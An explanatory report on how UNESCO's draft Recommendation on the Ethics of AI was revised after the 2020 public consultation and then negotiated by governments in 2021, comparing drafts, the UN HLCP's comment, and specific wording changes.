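The AHEG began reviewing the feedback in mid-August 2020 and met online from 31 August to 4 September to revise the May version. More than 100 observers from 43 Member States, intergovernmental bodies and non-governmental organizations registered for the meeting, according to IAMCR's *Ethics of artificial intelligence*, a surviving copy of UNESCO's account of the process. The April meeting had drawn more than 40 observers, who gave the experts written comments. Some governments could therefore follow and comment on the drafting well before the formal negotiations.

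### 50,000 comments in five days

UNESCO scheduled the sessions from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m., which gave the group 40 hours at most. It called reflecting people's concerns "as accurately as possible" an "ambitious task". To read all 50,000 comments together in that time, the experts would have had to read one every three seconds. If the 24 members had divided the comments among themselves from mid-August, each would have had about 100 a day, which is feasible but leaves little time for rewriting.

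How the group divided the work is unclear. In the spring, members had split into working groups with six coordinators, and they may have done so again. UNESCO's bioethics and science ethics staff supported them. If the experts worked mainly from summaries of the comments, like the one IRCAI helped to write, the people who wrote those summaries had much influence over which comments the experts noticed.

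UNESCO does not appear to have published replies to individual comments. On its page about the process, it wrote only that the experts took the "diversity of perspectives" into account. In October, Algora Lab invited workshop participants and the public to an online session on the changes, but the session was the workshop organizers' initiative. A year later, the rapporteur of the governments' negotiations produced a more detailed record, which listed disputed paragraphs, the states that objected and often the reasons for the outcome. Members of the public can compare the two drafts but cannot find out why the experts rejected a suggestion.

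### The two texts compared

| | May version | September draft |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 111 | 141 |
| Values | 6 | 4 |
| Principles | 12, in two groups | 10, in one list |
| Policy section | 11 policy actions under five goals | 10 policy areas |
| Paragraphs in the policy section | 59 | 83 |

The experts shortened the lists of values and principles but made the text longer, and they kept most of the ideas from the headings they removed. They merged human dignity with human rights. Diversity and inclusiveness, previously listed among the principles, became a value and replaced "leaving no one behind", much of which moved to the principle of fairness. The experts also removed human flourishing as a separate principle and moved its passages on quality of life and vulnerable people to the value of human dignity.

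The experts also stopped treating trustworthiness as a value. They now treated it as the result of putting the principles into practice, and they made monitoring by governments, companies, independent civil society and others essential to it. Dafna Feinholz of UNESCO, who presented the draft in November 2020, said that diversity had become a value to emphasize the problem of discrimination and bias (transcript of the Internet Governance Forum's *Strengthening Implementation Capacities for AI Ethics*, 2020).

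Feinholz also credited the consultation with the draft's "very strong language". Several verbs did become stronger between the May and September versions. States "are encouraged to introduce" impact assessments in the May version and "should introduce" them in the September one. They "should consider" an international legal framework for AI in May, but "should develop and implement" one in September. But states "are encouraged to consider" certification in both versions.

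The experts reorganized the policy section by subject. They separated culture from the environment, merged education with research, and added areas for ethical impact assessment, data, gender and health. *UNESCO’s First Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, a short outside summary, concluded that UNESCO saw AI as another way to reach its existing goals. The new headings fit that reading, because education, culture and gender equality were UNESCO concerns long before AI.

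The gender area has six paragraphs, whereas the May version had spread its measures for women across the passages on diversity, jobs, education and research. In September, the experts also asked governments to set aside public money for gender-related schemes, include a gender action plan in national digital policies, and build a gender perspective into ethical impact assessments. The UN system's comment had called for stronger treatment of gender bias, but the experts had reason to expand on gender even without it, because gender equality is one of UNESCO's two global priorities.

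Health and social well-being takes up twelve paragraphs, whereas the May draft mentioned health care only in lists of sectors. The experts now wanted humans to make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, and patients to help develop digital health tools. They asked governments to study whether AI contributes to depression, anxiety, isolation and addiction, and to protect people's right to tell easily whether they are dealing with a living being or a machine imitating one. This area also includes provisions on hate speech and on media coverage of AI, although they have little to do with health.

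The readiness assessment is a new tool that UNESCO would develop to measure how prepared a country is to apply the Recommendation, given its laws, schools, infrastructure and economy. At the same forum, Sally Radwan, an AHEG member who advised the Egyptian government on AI, explained the reason for it by comparing Egypt with Finland. A target of teaching 1% of the population about AI would mean about 50,000 people in Finland, where nearly everyone has finished secondary school. It would mean a million in Egypt, where official figures put literacy at 70%. Radwan argued that no single target could suit both, so the experts proposed to assess each country from its own starting point.

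### The UN system's comment

The HLCP's joint comment is the best one to trace through the revision, because the UN Chief Executives Board published it in full and many of its points are specific.

UNESCO had a large part in writing the comment. At the meeting of 29 July, some members wanted the draft to define terms such as AI and ethics. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination recorded that Gabriela Ramos, moderating for UNESCO, replied that some terms were hard to define and might have no agreed definition within the UN system. The comment contains nearly the same caveat, though the drafters may have included it before the meeting. The chair then asked UNESCO to work members' suggestions into the comment and submit it for their approval.

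The experts met several of the HLCP's requests:

- It suggested a shorter list of values that do not overlap, and the experts cut six to four.
- It questioned the two groups of principles, and in particular why fairness counted as a property of the technology. The experts put all the principles in one list.
- It wanted specific objectives as well as a general aim, and the experts added five.
- It found "cross-domain systems approach" and "fit-for-purpose governance responses" hard to translate. Both phrases are gone.
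- It wanted ethical impact assessment to have a more prominent place. The experts made it the first policy area.

The HLCP also asked what to do when principles conflict. A larger dataset, for example, may make a system less biased but intrude on more people's privacy. The committee suggested human rights law as a guide, along with "social dialogue", a labour policy term for negotiation and consultation among governments, employers and workers. The experts used both in a new paragraph on trade-offs. The May version does not mention "social dialogue", and the term is unusual in AI ethics, so it probably came from this comment or from a UN body that had worked on the comment, such as the International Labour Organization.

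The experts called trade-offs "inevitable" but wanted them settled "without compromising other principles or values", although a trade-off normally does compromise something. An official choosing between a larger dataset and stronger privacy would learn from this paragraph whom to consult, but would get little help deciding.

The HLCP wanted the experts to explain proportionality more clearly, and the result is mixed. The May draft in effect barred the chosen AI method from infringing "excessively" on the document's values. In September, the experts removed "excessively", so the method should not infringe on those values at all. They also required rigorous scientific foundations and a final human decision in matters of life and death. These additions make the principle stricter, but removing "excessively" makes it harder to reconcile with the paragraph that accepts trade-offs.

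The experts' clearest failure was that they did not shorten the text. The HLCP wanted fewer, simpler policy actions, limited to the essential ones, so that governments could put the text into practice quickly. The experts removed one heading and added 24 paragraphs. The HLCP was partly responsible, because it also asked for more on children, migrants, gender, labour rights, poorer countries, data governance and monitoring, and the experts could hardly add all of this while making the text shorter.

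The experts did not narrow the scope either, although the HLCP had asked them to. Their definition of an AI system's life cycle now extends to trade and financing. The HLCP had also suggested adding a principle of due diligence, meaning a duty to look for possible harms and deal with them. The experts mention due diligence in several places but did not make it a principle.

### What matching words can prove

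Two sentences in the September draft are almost identical to sentences in the HLCP's comment, and neither is in the May version. In paragraph 16, the experts wanted new technologies to offer people "new means to advocate, defend and exercise human rights". In paragraph 27, they wrote that "sustainable, privacy-protective data access frameworks" would make AI safe and secure. The HLCP had written "safe and trustworthy", and the rest of that sentence is the same.

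Two groups are very unlikely to have arrived at such wording independently, so the matches are good evidence that the experts adopted text from the UN system. The shorter list of values is much weaker evidence, because any reader of the May version might have proposed it. The matches do not show who first wrote the words, for three reasons.

First, the HLCP credited the human rights sentence to the UN Secretary-General's Call to Action, which other commenters could also have read. Second, UN bodies sent separate comments through the online form and may have reused their own sentences there. The data sentence, for instance, could have come from Global Pulse, a UN initiative on data and AI, which the UN Chief Executives Board listed as a member of the drafting group. Third, UNESCO led that group while its staff also supported the AHEG, so the same people may have carried wording from one text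 to the other.

The same caution applies even more to the civil-society submissions and the ODAI, where the matches are mostly of ideas and rarely of whole phrases.

### Three changes in wording

| Subject | May version | September draft |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data | Transparency "does not usually include sharing specific code or datasets" | Where serious harm to human rights is foreseeable, transparency "may also require the sharing of specific code or datasets" |
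| Decisions made with AI | "efforts need to be made to increase transparency and explainability" | People have "the right to be aware" of decisions that rely on AI algorithms |
| Safety research | Research on the risks of approaches to "long-term AI", in order "to avoid catastrophic harms" | Research on "potential safety and security risks of AI technologies" |

The change on code matters most to companies. They could have cited the May draft as a reason to keep their code and data private. In September, the experts accepted that serious risks to human rights might outweigh that reason. They did not specify who would receive the material, and it matters greatly whether that is a court, a regulator or the general public.

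The experts added a right to know about automated decisions. This had no real equivalent in the May version, which asked for efforts towards transparency but did not entitle anyone to information. The experts also let people ask the company or public body for an explanation. Knowing about a decision supports other protections, since someone who does not know that an algorithm rejected their application is unlikely to contest the result.

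The third change made the sentence on safety research clearer but also weakened it. In May, the experts did not specify who should support the research or define "long-term AI", a phrase that seems to refer to more advanced future systems. In September, they addressed the request to states and extended it to all AI technologies, but removed the text's only reference to catastrophic harm. A government could now meet the request by funding research only on the faults of existing systems.

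It is unclear why the experts dropped the phrase. The HLCP did not ask them to, and neither did GPD or Open Net. The HLCP had complained in general about unclear terms, and "long-term AI" is one, but that would not explain why the experts also cut "catastrophic harms".

### What governments did with the changes

Governments had until the end of 2020 to comment on the September draft. Forty-eight Member States, about a quarter of UNESCO's members, and two observers did so. The secretariat spent January and February 2021 working their comments into the text. By April, the text again had eleven policy areas.

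The formal negotiations took place in April and June. Over the two sessions, governments went through more than 300 amendments in just over 40 hours, according to the UNESCO rapporteur's report. The AHEG's meeting on 50,000 comments was about as long. Governments could also explain their amendments to each other during the discussions, whereas people who commented through the online form in 2020 had no chance to explain their comments.

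Singapore objected to the clause on sharing code because it did not say who should receive code or datasets. It argued that such a general requirement could infringe privacy and intellectual property rights and weaken cybersecurity. The other governments considered the clause important and kept it with small changes, but they did not settle who should receive the material.

Some governments wanted to keep to the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The compromise was to drop the word "right" for being informed about algorithms and for access to information, but keep it for privacy. In the final text, which UNESCO (2021) adopted on 23 November, people "should be fully informed" when AI contributes to a decision.

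In practice, people may have gained more than they lost. Under the same paragraph, they should now be able to learn the reasons for a decision affecting their rights and freedoms, and to put their case to a staff member with the power to correct it. This is much closer than the September draft to GPD's request that people be able to challenge such decisions. The Recommendation is not binding, so the word "right" would not by itself have given anyone a claim in court.

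Governments also improved the guidance on trade-offs. They added a mention of possible "tensions" between values and principles, and required any limit on human rights to have a lawful basis and to be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. This gives the official with the dataset a test to apply. Under the principle of proportionality, they added that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. The final text keeps both sentences shared with the HLCP's comment, the one on human rights unchanged and the one on data with two extra words.

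The two assessments caused more disagreement. Russia wanted UNESCO to offer them only on request and thought the section on monitoring put too much emphasis on evaluation, which it did not regard as UNESCO's job. It also asked for "Ethical Impact Assessment" to be in lower case, presumably because the capitals made it look like an official UNESCO instrument. Many governments disagreed and pointed out that the text now offered both tools only to "interested Member States". The capitals stayed in that paragraph. Elsewhere, governments weakened the request a little by asking states to introduce frameworks for impact assessments, "such as" an ethical one.

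Governments also accepted Russia's proposal to add the words "on a voluntary basis" to the opening recommendation to states. In *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), Global Partners Digital noted that many states had stressed this point during the negotiations, but still expected the text to carry considerable normative weight.

Many governments have since accepted the offer. In November 2025, UNESCO (2025) reported that the readiness assessment was under way in more than 70 countries, and that a project supported by the European Commission was piloting both tools in 18. In Kenya, the readiness assessment put internet connectivity at 17% in rural areas and 44% in urban ones, the kind of difference in starting points within a single country that Radwan had described.
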